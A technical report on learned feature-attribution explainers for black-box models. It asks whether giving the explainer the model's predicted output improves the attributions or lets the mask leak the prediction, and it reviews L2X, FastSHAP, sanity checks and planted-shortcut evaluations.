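# Output-aware feature attribution: should an explainer see the prediction it explains?

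## How a network learns to explain another model

Output-aware feature attribution is a technique for explaining a machine-learning model's predictions. A second neural network, the explainer, receives an input and the model's prediction for it, then scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the prediction. Most explainers of this kind receive only the input. Adding the prediction might make their scores more accurate, or it might give the explainer a shortcut that only makes the scores look more accurate. This report examines which of the two happens.

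The explained model is a black box throughout. Anyone can send it an input and read the result, but nobody can inspect its weights. The predicted output is whatever the model returns for an input, right or wrong, and the true label is the correct answer in the dataset.

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, for a single prediction. Take a sentiment classifier and the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb." If the classifier returns "positive", an attribution might give "superb" a high score, "drags" a negative one and "the" something near zero. For an image, the features are pixels or patches. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. For a husky in the snow, the classifier returned "wolf",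 and the attribution highlighted the snow. They showed a set of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students, first without attributions and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

How much a feature matters depends on what it is compared with. To score the snow in a photograph, for example, a method must assume what the photograph would look like without snow. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

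### Querying the model afresh for each input

The best-known methods for explaining black-box models compute each explanation from scratch. LIME (Ribeiro et al.) makes thousands of altered copies of the input, with words deleted or patches greyed out, and runs the model being explained on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also runs the model on inputs with parts missing but combines the results so that the scores approximate Shapley values.

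Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a prediction, the players are the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. For example, suppose a classifier gives a probability of "positive" of 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". If "not" is added first, it changes the output by −0.1, and "good" then changes it by −0.3. If "good" is added first, it changes the output by +0.4, and "not" then changes it by −0.8. The averages are −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". They add up to −0.4, which is the difference between the probabilities for the full text and the empty one. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose scores add up in this way, only Shapley values satisfy a short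 list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

Two features have only four subsets, but an image cut into a 14-by-14 grid has 2 to the power of 196, so SHAP has to work from a sample, and even that is slow. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) timed the common version, Kernel SHAP, on 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. It took 453.69 minutes, while their own explainer, a network that produces all the scores in one forward pass, took 0.04 minutes.

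That network had first needed 693.57 minutes of training, so on these figures it saves time overall after explaining roughly 1,500 images. There is less reason to train an explainer when the explained model's internals are available. Grad-CAM, which uses that model's gradients and activations and so cannot be applied to a black box, took 0.38 minutes with no training.

Cutting the number of queries makes the explanations unstable. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, ran Kernel SHAP repeatedly on the same restaurant reviews, changing only the random seed. With 200 sampled subsets per review, the word rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.16, and two runs shared about one of their top five words. With 2,000 subsets, the correlation rose to 0.37, but each review took 33 seconds. Their learned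 explainer takes under 50 milliseconds per review and gives the same scores every time because it does no sampling.

Learned explainers, also known as amortized explainers, thus move computation from each explanation to a training phase. They are still faster than methods that search anew for each input. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) report in *Learn to Rank* that their explainer takes 0.016 seconds per image, while a method that optimizes its attribution separately for each image takes 13.6 seconds. However, they acknowledge that each new model to be explained needs a newly trained explainer.

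### An explainer and an approximator

No dataset of correct attributions exists, so an explainer network has to learn from some other training signal. Much later work builds on L2X ("learning to explain"), which Chen, Song and colleagues presented in *Learning to Explain* (2018). L2X trains two networks together. In one experiment, they applied it to a small classifier that distinguished handwritten threes from eights with 99.7% accuracy. They divided each image into 49 patches and used L2X to select the four that mattered most.

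The explainer takes an image and scores each of its 49 patches. The four highest-scoring patches stay, and zeros replace the rest. The pattern of kept and removed patches is the mask. A second network, the approximator, takes the masked image and tries to predict the explained model's output for the full image. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the approximator's error, so the approximator learns to make better use of the patches it gets and the explainer learns to keep more useful ones. The only data needed are unlabeled images and the explained model's output probabilities for them.

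The explainer should maximize I(x_S; y), the mutual information between the kept features x_S and the predicted output y. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the classifier returns "3" for half the images and "8" for the other half, there is one bit of uncertainty about the output before any patches are seen. Four patches carry one bit of information about the output if they always show which digit the classifier returns, and none if they contain only empty background. I(x_S; y) is the average of log [p(x_S, y) / (p(x_S) p(y))], which is zero when x_S and y are independent.

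Chen and colleagues proved that, for a single input, the ideal explainer picks the feature subset S that minimizes the average of log [1 / p(y | x_S)], weighted by the explained model's output probabilities for the full input. In other words, it keeps the features that, on their own, make the model's actual output least surprising.

One obstacle to using this definition is that p(y | x_S) is unknown, because the explained model takes whole images, not fragments. The approximator estimates this distribution. The average log-probability it assigns to the output cannot exceed the average under the true p(y | x_S), so raising it raises a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound is exact when the approximator matches the true distribution, but with a poor approximator, a good choice of features can get a low score.

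The other obstacle is the choice of patches. There are 211,876 ways to pick four out of 49, too many to try for each image. A hard cut-off also gives the training procedure no direction for adjusting the scores, because a small change either does nothing or abruptly replaces one patch with another. Chen and colleagues got around this with a sampling method called the Gumbel-softmax. They add random noise to the scores and convert the result into weights that sum to one, sharpened so that nearly all the weight lands on a single patch. They do this four times and give each patch the largest of its four weights. During training, they multiply the image by these weights, so patches fade smoothly instead of vanishing, and small changes in the scores have small, traceable effects. The noise also makes the explainer try different selections. After training, the explainer keeps the top four patches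 without adding noise, and the approximator is no longer needed.

On the digits, the classifier gave the same answer from the four selected patches as from the full image in 95.8% of cases. On film reviews, ten words out of as many as 400 were enough to reproduce a sentiment classifier's output for about 90% of the reviews. People who saw only those ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, slightly more often than people who had read the whole review (83.3%). Chen and colleagues rightly ran the automatic tests on the explained model itself, not on the approximator, although an image that is mostly zeros is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The tests establish that the selected features suffice for the output, but a model may have relied on other features that would also have sufficed.

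### Imitating attributions that already exist

Another way to get a training signal is to compute attributions for some inputs with a slow method and train a network to reproduce them. Yang and colleagues estimated Shapley values with a stable method that took about 184 seconds per restaurant review, then trained an explainer built on the language model BERT to predict these values from the text. The explainer reached high accuracy with as few as 5,000 examples, but computing the values for 5,000 reviews at that speed would take more than ten days on one graphics processor.

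Pan, Moniz and Chawla (2024) object in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* that an imitator can be no better than what it imitates. The objection holds for Yang and colleagues' explainer, which may pick up some of the noise in its reference scores if they are noisy. Pan and colleagues also apply it to FastSHAP, where it is only partly right. FastSHAP is trained to estimate Shapley values, so it shares any flaws they have as a measure of importance, but it never trains on precomputed ones. Its training draws a random subset of features and compares the sum of the explainer's scores for that subset with the change in the output when those features are present instead of absent. It then reduces the squared difference between the two. Jethani and colleagues proved that the best possible explainer returns the exact Shapley values if subset sizes are weighted correctly and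 the scores for all features are forced to add up to the full change.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Mechanically, L2X works just as well if the approximator predicts the true label instead of the model's output. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) defines the task so that the target can follow either the distribution the data came from or a trained model, and this choice determines whether the explanation is about the data or the model.

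In the example of the husky in the snow, an explainer trained on the classifier's predictions has to keep the snow, because nothing else in the picture would lead an approximator to predict "wolf". An explainer trained on true labels would do better to keep the muzzle and ears, because these go with "husky". Those features reasonably distinguish huskies from wolves, but they don't help find out what is wrong with the classifier. For an accurate model, predictions and true labels mostly agree. The film-review classifier in the L2X experiments was right about 90% of the time, so the two would have differed on about one review in ten. Those reviews are the classifier's errors, which someone debugging it most needs explained.

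Neither aim is wrong in itself. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts applicants, who need the model explained because they want to know why it made its prediction about them, with biologists, who care about the model only as a way to look for an underlying causal relationship.

An explainer must be trained on the model's predicted outputs to explain the model, but this training does not guarantee that it will. Suppose two columns of a table always hold the same value and the explained model uses only one of them. Both columns carry the same information about the output, so the L2X objective does not favor the one the model uses, and a correlation in the data affects the explanation of the model. Shapley values have the same problem when the method fills in missing features with values that usually accompany the features present. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*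 (2020) proves that, as the explained model approaches a perfect model of the data, these Shapley values become an explanation of the data. In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) treat explanations of the model alone and of the model combined with the dependencies in the data as valid for different users, and propose a method that reports both.

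### Two wirings

When the aim is to explain the model, the predicted output serves as a target in training. The explainer may or may not also receive it as an input. An input-only explainer computes E(x), a function of the input x alone. L2X's explainer works this way, as does Yang and colleagues' network, which takes only the text but returns scores for the predicted label. An output-aware explainer computes E(x, y), where y is the predicted output. Anyone who wants a prediction explained normally has it already, so supplying y takes no extra work.

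Jethani and colleagues write the FastSHAP explainer as a function of an input x and a class y. This notation can mislead, because the network they built takes only x and returns a separate set of scores for every class. The user then selects the scores for y. Schinagl and colleagues do feed the class into their explainer, as a learned vector. By default, they use the class that the explained model ranks highest.

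In a design like L2X, the approximator's only task is to predict y from the features the explainer kept. An explainer that computes E(x, y) receives y as input, and nothing in the objective stops it from passing y to the approximator through the pattern of the mask, a failure called encoding.

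## What the predicted output adds to the input

Giving the explainer y is worth the risk of encoding only if y provides information that x does not. The argument that it cannot, because the explained model computed y from x, has gaps and applies to only one of the three ways an output can enter.

### Target, input or choice of class

An explainer can use a model's output as a training target, as an input, or to choose which class to explain. L2X uses it only as a training target. Training on a different model's outputs would therefore produce a different explainer. Once trained, the explainer computes a list of weights from the input alone, so the list is the same whatever the model returns for that input.

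In *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020) also give the explainer the model's output, a vector of class probabilities, along with the text or image.

A user can also ask about a class that the model did not return, such as what supports "negative" in a review that the model classified as positive. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its scores e(x, c) for an input x differ between at least two classes c. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are all class-dependent, and the user can set c to the predicted class, the true label or any other class. Schinagl and colleagues' explainer can draw a separate map for each class it receives. It is output-aware only when c is the predicted class.

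### Why the output may be redundant

If the explained model f is deterministic, an input-only explainer that could learn any function could match any output-aware one. For an output-aware explainer E(x, y), where y = f(x), the input-only explainer E′(x) = E(x, f(x)) computes the output itself and returns the same scores.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) makes this argument, although it proposes an output-aware method, which first predicts a label for a text and then selects the words that justify the label. Since the predicted label is a function of the text, the two steps together are also a function of the text, and a theorem about selectors that see only the text still applies to them. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a class-dependent method stops being class-dependent if it always explains the predicted class.

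The argument assumes that the input determines the output, that the explainer serves a single model, and that the input-only network has enough capacity and training to learn the best function. It also applies only to the output the model returned. If a user wants to know about some other class, the explainer cannot determine from x which class that is.

### Learning the model a second time

E′ contains a copy of f. An output-aware explainer needs to learn only which features account for the model's output, while an input-only explainer must also learn to predict that output. A small input-only explainer may lack the capacity to represent a large f. Even a large one has to infer f from a limited sample, and it will probably do worst where the model behaves unexpectedly, such as on inputs the model gets wrong.

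Liang and colleagues think an explainer that sees only the input is hard to train. Its only signal is the approximator's error, which has to travel back through the approximator and the sampled mask. They call this the information transmission problem and expect the output to ease it by giving the explainer a more direct clue. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* similarly argues that a long text contains many short phrases that point to one label or another, and that a selector that must sort them without the label may settle on a poor solution. Capacity was probably not the obstacle in Liang and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, since both the explainer and the explained model were convolutional networks of modest size.

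The two papers have different implications for regression, where the output is a number instead of a class. Liang and colleagues expect the output to be especially useful there because it carries more information. According to *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, regression already gives a selector richer feedback during training, which suggests that the selector needs less help. Neither paper's main experiments can settle this, since they all involve classification. Liang and colleagues' five tasks each have only two classes, so the whole output amounts to a single number.

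None of this contradicts the redundancy argument, which is about what a network could learn, not what it will learn. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes its label-aware selector as a special case of the ordinary selector with an inductive bias, a built-in preference that steers training toward some of the functions the network could already learn. If this bias explains the advantage of seeing the output, the advantage should shrink as training data grow or as f gets easier to learn, and it should be small for a model that only distinguishes threes from eights. Liang and colleagues did find that their explainer scored lower without the output, but encoding could also produce such a difference.

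### A model that can go either way

The redundancy argument fails outright when the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose a review contains the phrases "good plot" and "bad acting", and on each run the sentiment model picks one of them at random and ignores the rest of the text. With probability 0.6 it picks "good plot" and returns "positive", and with probability 0.4 it picks "bad acting" and returns "negative". The explainer has to identify the phrase that led to a particular verdict.

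An input-only explainer receives the same review every time. If it always names "good plot", it is right in 60% of runs, which is the best it can do. An explainer that names "good plot" with probability q and "bad acting" otherwise is right with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. More data or a bigger network cannot raise this limit, because the verdict is not in the review. An output-aware explainer also sees the verdict, so it can always be right by naming "good plot" when the verdict is positive and "bad acting" when it is negative.

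The input-only explainer could instead score the phrases 0.6 and 0.4. Those scores would be a fair account of how the model treats this review in general, but they wouldn't explain why the model classified it as negative this time.

L2X is designed to give the general account. The ideal selection that Chen and colleagues derived minimizes the average surprise over all the outputs the model might return, so it cannot vary with the verdict, and it can be odd. Suppose the model returns "positive" for 90% of reviews containing "good plot" and 10% of those containing "bad acting", and gives this review a 60% chance of being positive. Keeping "good plot" leaves an average surprise of 0.6 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.1), or 1.42 bits. Keeping "bad acting" leaves 2.05 bits, but keeping "the", which is equally common in positive and negative reviews, leaves only 1 bit. An ideal L2X explainer with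 room for one word or phrase would therefore select "the" over either phrase that the model uses.

An output-aware explainer that always keeps the right phrase lowers the average uncertainty about the verdict to 0.15 bits, compared with 0.97 bits after reading the entire review. A phrase cannot hold more information about the verdict than the review it comes from, so the extra information lies in the choice of phrase. A correct attribution in this example therefore has to reveal the verdict.

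The output helps here only because it shows which phrase the model used. If the second phrase were "good acting", the model would return "positive" whichever phrase it used, and an output-aware explainer would be right 60% of the time, the same as one that sees only the input.

Without the randomness, the gap disappears in principle. If the model relies on "good plot" every time it gets this review, an input-only explainer can learn to name that phrase and always be right. Most classifiers are deterministic in this way. They compute the same class probabilities whenever they get the same input, and their output is random only if the class is then sampled from those probabilities. Language models that sample their words are the main exception. An input hidden from the explainer has the same effect as randomness. If a lender's model also uses a credit history that the explainer does not receive,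 two applications that look identical can get different decisions, so the decision carries information about the missing history.

### The output as a stand-in for the model

Liang and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on randomness. An attribution describes what a particular model does with a particular input, so an explainer should map both to scores. In symbols, this is a function E: X × M → Z, where X is the set of inputs, M the set of models and Z the set of possible score lists. *MASE* (2025), which proposes a way of explaining language-processing models, defines attributions in the same way. Liang and colleagues worry that the masks of an input-only explainer such as L2X may reflect the input and have little to do with the model. Since it is hard to feed one whole network into another, they compromise by using the output in place of the model, which gives E: X ×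 Y → Z, where Y is the set of outputs.

The worry is overstated for an explainer that serves a single model. When M contains only one model, a function of the input and the model is just a function of the input, and training on the model's outputs already makes the explainer's weights depend on that model. Liang and colleagues randomized the model their explainer was explaining and compared the masks before and after. The correlation was only 9.39%, so the masks depend on the model. But they tested the complete method, so the result can't show that this dependence comes from feeding in the output.

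The output is more useful to an explainer that serves several models, because x no longer determines y. If one model calls a review positive and another calls it negative, the explainer can use the output to identify which model it is explaining, but it can't if the models agree. One output also gives very little information about a whole model. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 inputs and therefore 2^1024 deterministic yes-or-no classifiers. Knowing the output for one input rules out half of these, which leaves 2^1023.

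The remaining classifiers may rely on quite different features. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP scores on cases where all five made the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, one tree-based model and the logistic regression both rated certain people high-risk, but the tree-based model's top feature was prior convictions and the regression's was age. Some of the disagreement between trees and regression may arise because the study used different versions of SHAP for them. But the tree-based models all used the same version, and the average correlation between pairs of them was still only 0.68.

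*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two deep networks can return the same label for every input and yet have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. Many attribution methods use gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in each feature. An explainer that receives only the shared label therefore cannot reproduce both networks' gradient-based scores. However, different attributions do not prove that two models work differently inside, as Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*.

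Schinagl and colleagues demonstrated this problem with an image classifier for which they had already trained an explainer. They trained the classifier further, adding a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses, after which it recognized sunglasses with a circle 100% of the time. When the old explainer received such images with the class "sunglasses", it highlighted the features that usually distinguish sunglasses. The class label was correct but contained no information about the circle. The circle appeared in the explanation only over several rounds of adjustment with the altered classifier's gradients, which are not available from a black box.

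The explainers transferred much better between two ordinary classifiers. Schinagl and colleagues used a score that is high if the classifier's confidence rises quickly as the top-ranked pixels are added and falls quickly as they are removed. An explainer trained for one classifier scored 0.650 on the other, compared with 0.715 for an explainer trained for that other classifier. The test included only images that the classifiers got right, for which different classifiers plausibly rely on similar parts of the object. An image and a class may therefore be enough to explain a model that uses the same evidence as most others, but people often want an explanation in order to find out whether a model does so.

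More outputs are a better substitute for the model, though still an incomplete one. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) built a single explainer for many tabular models that doesn't query any of them. It takes a whole dataset of inputs and a model's predictions for them. To train it, they generated synthetic datasets, fitted a small network to each and used that network's Shapley values as targets. They acknowledge that predictions do not determine attributions, so their explainer is meant to estimate the average attribution across the models and datasets that could have produced the predictions. On 11 real datasets, the correlation between its scores and the exact Shapley values of a random forest ranged from 0.098 to 0.897.

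For comparison, Fonseca and Stoyanovich gave another network ten of the forest's actual attributions per dataset to learn from. It did better on seven of the 11 datasets, in one case with a correlation of 0.962 against 0.397. Shapley values depend on how a model responds when features are missing or altered, and its predictions for complete, unaltered rows may reveal little about that.

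## How an explainer that does not see the output misattributes behaviour

An attribution can be wrong even when the highlighted words look sensible. An explainer trained on thousands of film reviews learns that words like "superb" and "dull" usually matter, and it may keep highlighting them in a review where the model being explained relied on something else. Liang and colleagues call this the sanity problem. They think both L2X and VIBI, a later input-only explainer that adds a constraint to keep explanations brief, are at risk of it.

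### Replacing the model with a random one

The name comes from a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some attributions for photographs looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines. A bird classifier could plausibly use a bird's outline, but an edge detector traces that outline without using any classifier.

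One test computes attributions for a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and computes attributions again for the same images. If the two sets are alike, they cannot explain anything the network learned. A second test trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorize, and compares its attributions with those of a network trained on the true labels.

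Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network was randomized. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Its maps still showed the bird's outline after several layers had been randomized, but lost their pattern of positive and negative scores almost at once.

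The test needs adapting for input-only explainers, whose masks stay the same if the model is swapped after training. A fair version would train a new explainer on the randomized model's outputs and compare the two explainers' masks. Liang and colleagues found a 9.39% correlation for their own explainer, which means that the masks before and after randomization shared slightly less than one of their ten words on average, compared with half a word for two random choices of ten words from a 200-word review. With shuffled labels, the correlation was 10.25%. Liang and colleagues did not report the test for L2X or VIBI, so it provides no evidence that either has the problem.

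Failing the test does not prove that a method ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map may show the digit for both a trained network and a random one. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of the image was missing, Guided Backpropagation's maps for that network differed clearly from its maps for a random one. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model.

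Passing the test proves even less, because a random network behaves so differently from a trained one that the test will detect almost any dependence on the model. An explainer that has learned the model's usual behaviour but misses every exception would pass easily.

### The word "refund"

Suppose a classifier first checks each product review for the word "refund". If the word is there, the classifier returns "negative" and ignores the rest of the text. Otherwise, it classifies the review by its sentiment words. Of 1,000 reviews, 20 contain "refund", and 10 of those are otherwise positive, such as "Lovely shoes, and the refund for the second pair came quickly."

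An explainer that always highlights sentiment words is right about 980 reviews and wrong about all 20 that contain "refund". Seeing the output would help with half of these errors. In the ten otherwise positive reviews, the explainer would give a word like "lovely" as the reason for a negative verdict. An output-aware explainer can learn that this mismatch means something else determined the verdict, and a person reading the explanation might notice it too. The other ten reviews contain a word like "awful" and get a negative verdict. Because the word fits the verdict, the output doesn't reveal that the classifier ignored it.

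The explainer is right 98% of the time, and it scores even higher on the measure available to developers. They don't know the correct attributions, so they usually check how often the highlighted words alone reproduce the model's verdict. Here that happens for 99% of reviews, because "awful" on its own also produces "negative". But the 20 failures contain the only behaviour of this classifier that would surprise its developers. On reviews where the verdict conflicts with the apparent sentiment, the explainer would score 0%.

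Querying the classifier again without "refund" would expose the rule in the otherwise positive reviews, since the verdict changes to positive. In the otherwise negative reviews, deleting "refund" alone does not change the verdict, because the classifier then uses "awful". Shapley values would divide the credit equally between the two words, since either is enough for a negative verdict.

Real classifiers can learn exceptions like this from very few examples. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting actors' names into 0.3% of the training set. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The model correctly classified 84.09% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54.30% when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original. When 1% of the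 training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every test review whose planted name conflicted with the review's sentiment.

### Misses in published examples

Liang and colleagues illustrate the sanity problem with four film reviews. In two of them, the model being explained makes one prediction from the full text and the opposite prediction from the ten words that VIBI selected. The two predictions agree in all four reviews when Liang and colleagues' own explainer selects the words.

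Liang and colleagues chose these examples themselves, but disagreements also occurred across the test set. Given only the words VIBI selected, the model repeated its original verdict for 90.79% of reviews and changed it for about one in eleven. They also trained a new network to predict the model's verdict from VIBI's words, and it did no better, agreeing with the model 90.12% of the time. This suggests that the failures didn't occur simply because the model had never been trained on texts with most words blanked out.

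The failures show that the ten words were not enough to produce the verdict, but not that VIBI ignored the model, since some verdicts may depend on more than ten words. A success also doesn't mean that VIBI found the words the model used. When Liang and colleagues removed VIBI's ten words and kept all the others, the model still gave its original verdict for 80.36% of reviews.

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the other example. A Yelp review calls a pizza "better than most chain pizza" but "not amazing on the cheese", and the explained model classifies it as negative. SHAP, run with over 8,000 queries for each review, gives "not amazing" as one of the reasons. A learned explainer trained to imitate SHAP misses the phrase and also gets "Better than" wrong.

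This explainer probably did have access to the output. The paper's main text defines the score for each word as W_y e_i(x) + b_y, where e_i(x) is the language model's internal representation of the i-th word and the weights W_y depend on the class y, usually the predicted one. An appendix to the later version by Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives the formula without y, so there is some doubt about which formula they used. If the main text is right, the example shows that access to the output does not prevent misattribution. The verdict "negative" does not determine how much "not amazing" contributed to it. The explainer was also limited to a linear function of each word's representation, and it learned from rough SHAP estimates based on only 12 random orderings of the words.

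Monteiro Paes and colleagues' remedy is to predict which explanations will be poor and spend extra queries on those. They propose two warning signs. One requires training 20 explainers from different random starting points and measuring how much their scores for the same input vary. The other is a separate network that learns to predict the explainer's error from the input. Inputs that look safe keep the fast explanation. For the rest, the method computes a new estimate by querying the model and returns a weighted average:

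λ × (learned explanation) + (1 − λ) × (queried explanation)

It chooses λ separately for each group of inputs with similar predicted error, and sets it higher in groups where the learned explanations are better.

On the Yelp reviews, the predicted errors had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the actual errors, but on a dataset of news articles the correlation was only 0.23. In the 5% of Yelp reviews where the learned scores agreed least with SHAP's, the two were negatively correlated, so the learned scores tended to rank unimportant words above important ones. Using extra queries on half of the reviews made the correlation for the worst 5% positive.

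Both warning signs could miss the "refund" rule. Twenty explainers that all ignore the word would agree, which would look like confidence. The error-predicting network could learn to expect errors when "refund" appears, but, like the explainer, it would need enough examples of the word.

### Planting a feature that the model must use

SHAP only estimates which features matter, so comparing an explainer with it cannot establish which ones the model used. The data cannot establish this either, because a model does not necessarily use every informative feature, as Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. Several research groups have therefore built models whose reliance on a particular feature is known in advance.

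Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, randomly relabelled photographs of two bird species. They then altered every photograph that had received one particular label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. Because the birds' appearance did not predict the random labels, a network that reaches 95% accuracy on such data must be using the alteration.

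Almost all of the attribution should have fallen on the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution in a region that covered 40% of the image. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that its absence had led to the other label. LIME and SHAP query the model and explain a chosen class, so an explainer can misattribute behaviour even when it has far more information than a single output.

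Zhou and colleagues also tested selectors that see only the text, which are closer to L2X. Each selector chose words from a beer review, and a classifier trained alongside it predicted the label from those words alone. The labels were again random, and the only clue to them was whether the review used "the" or "a" throughout. The selectors found these articles almost perfectly in nearly every run. The researchers then made the articles informative in only one half of each review. The selectors, especially one trained by reinforcement learning, picked some useless articles from the other half and missed some useful ones, although the classifiers' accuracy stayed above 97%.

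In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words in real texts and checked that the model had learned to use them. They required the model to classify new texts containing the planted words almost perfectly, and a model trained on the original texts to do no better than chance on them. Sarpong and Commey recommend this approach because you cannot learn what a model relies on by asking people which words matter.

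The methods often found a single planted word but did worse when the rule involved two. On a dataset of toxic comments, LIME always ranked a single planted word first for a BERT model. When the word determined the label only alongside a second planted word, 59% of LIME's top two words were the planted ones. Results were similar when the planted rule reversed a text's original label, as "refund" does in a positive review.

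Newer tests vary what the model has learned and how strongly it relies on what it learned. Lee (2025), in *XAI-Units*, provides models whose internal mechanisms are known, including features that cancel each other out and outputs that jump suddenly. Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether attribution methods scored their planted actor's name higher than a random name. LIME separated the two about as well as a new method that uses the model's internals, but it needed 3,000 queries per review. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image classifiers with a planted shortcut in 0% to 100% of the training images, in ten-point steps. The attribution that its method gave to real concepts fell as expected when the classifiers relied more on the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets.

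*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of texts that differed by one edit to test whether attributions to a language model's internal features identified the ones the edit had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 when the edit inserted something but only 0.520 when it removed something. The low score for removals fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that absences are hard to attribute. The ground truth was less certain than in the other tests, because the model's output moved in the expected direction for only 70% to 77% of the pairs.

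### Whether an input-only explainer can learn the exceptions

Since the input determines the verdict, nothing prevents an input-only explainer from learning to highlight "refund" where it occurs and sentiment words everywhere else.

Training on predicted outputs also rewards the explainer for keeping "refund", more than the average scores suggest. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 reviews are otherwise positive, including the ten with "refund", and the explainer keeps only sentiment words. The best an approximator can do when it receives positive words is to give "negative" a probability of 2%. Each of the ten exceptions adds log₂(1/0.02), or 5.6 bits, to the loss, while each of the other 490 reviews adds 0.03 bits. The ten exceptions account for 80% of the total loss, although they are 1% of the reviews. Keeping "refund" would remove the entire loss.

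The explainer is not rewarded for highlighting "refund" in the ten otherwise negative reviews, because "awful" already predicts the verdict perfectly there. An explainer that has learned to react to "refund" will probably highlight it in those reviews too, but the objective doesn't require it to. Showing the explainer the output would not change this.

Whether the explainer learns the rule depends largely on how many exceptions its training data contains. At the same rate, 50,000 reviews would contain 500 positive ones with "refund", which is probably enough, but a sample of 100 would contain one on average. Better training can also make up for some of what the explainer doesn't see. When Liang and colleagues withheld the output from their own explainer, the words it selected still reproduced the model's verdict for 92.47% of reviews, compared with 90.79% for VIBI. VIBI's training method,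 rather than the missing output, therefore probably caused some of its failures. To measure what the output contributes, researchers could plant a rule like "refund" in a classifier, train the same explainer with and without the output, and score the exceptions separately.

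## When the choice of features gives away the prediction

An explainer that trains together with an approximator, as in L2X, can get a perfect score without keeping any feature that the explained model used. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example in which the explainer keeps only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. The approximator learns to predict the class from the word's position alone, so it is always right. The explanations are worthless because they don't depend on which words the classifier used. For "The plot drags but the acting is superb", which the classifier calls positive, the explainer keeps "superb" only because that word comes last. For "I loved every minute of it", it keeps "it".

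This is encoding, because the mask reveals information about the output that the values of the kept features don't. The code doesn't have to use positions. An explainer could instead keep a period in positive texts and a comma in negative ones.

### Encoding with and without the output

An output-aware explainer can use the first-word code without reading the text, because it needs only one rule for each value of y. Finding the words that swayed the classifier is much harder. Joint training also encourages the code. If the explainer happens to keep early words slightly more often in negative texts, the approximator can use this pattern to lower its error, and training then pushes the explainer to strengthen the pattern. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore predicts that its label-aware selector will encode more than an ordinary one, and adds a third network that discourages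 the selector from leaving out informative words.

An input-only explainer can encode the prediction in its choice of features in the same way, but it must first predict f(x) from x. Withholding the output therefore protects against encoding only to the extent that f is hard to learn.

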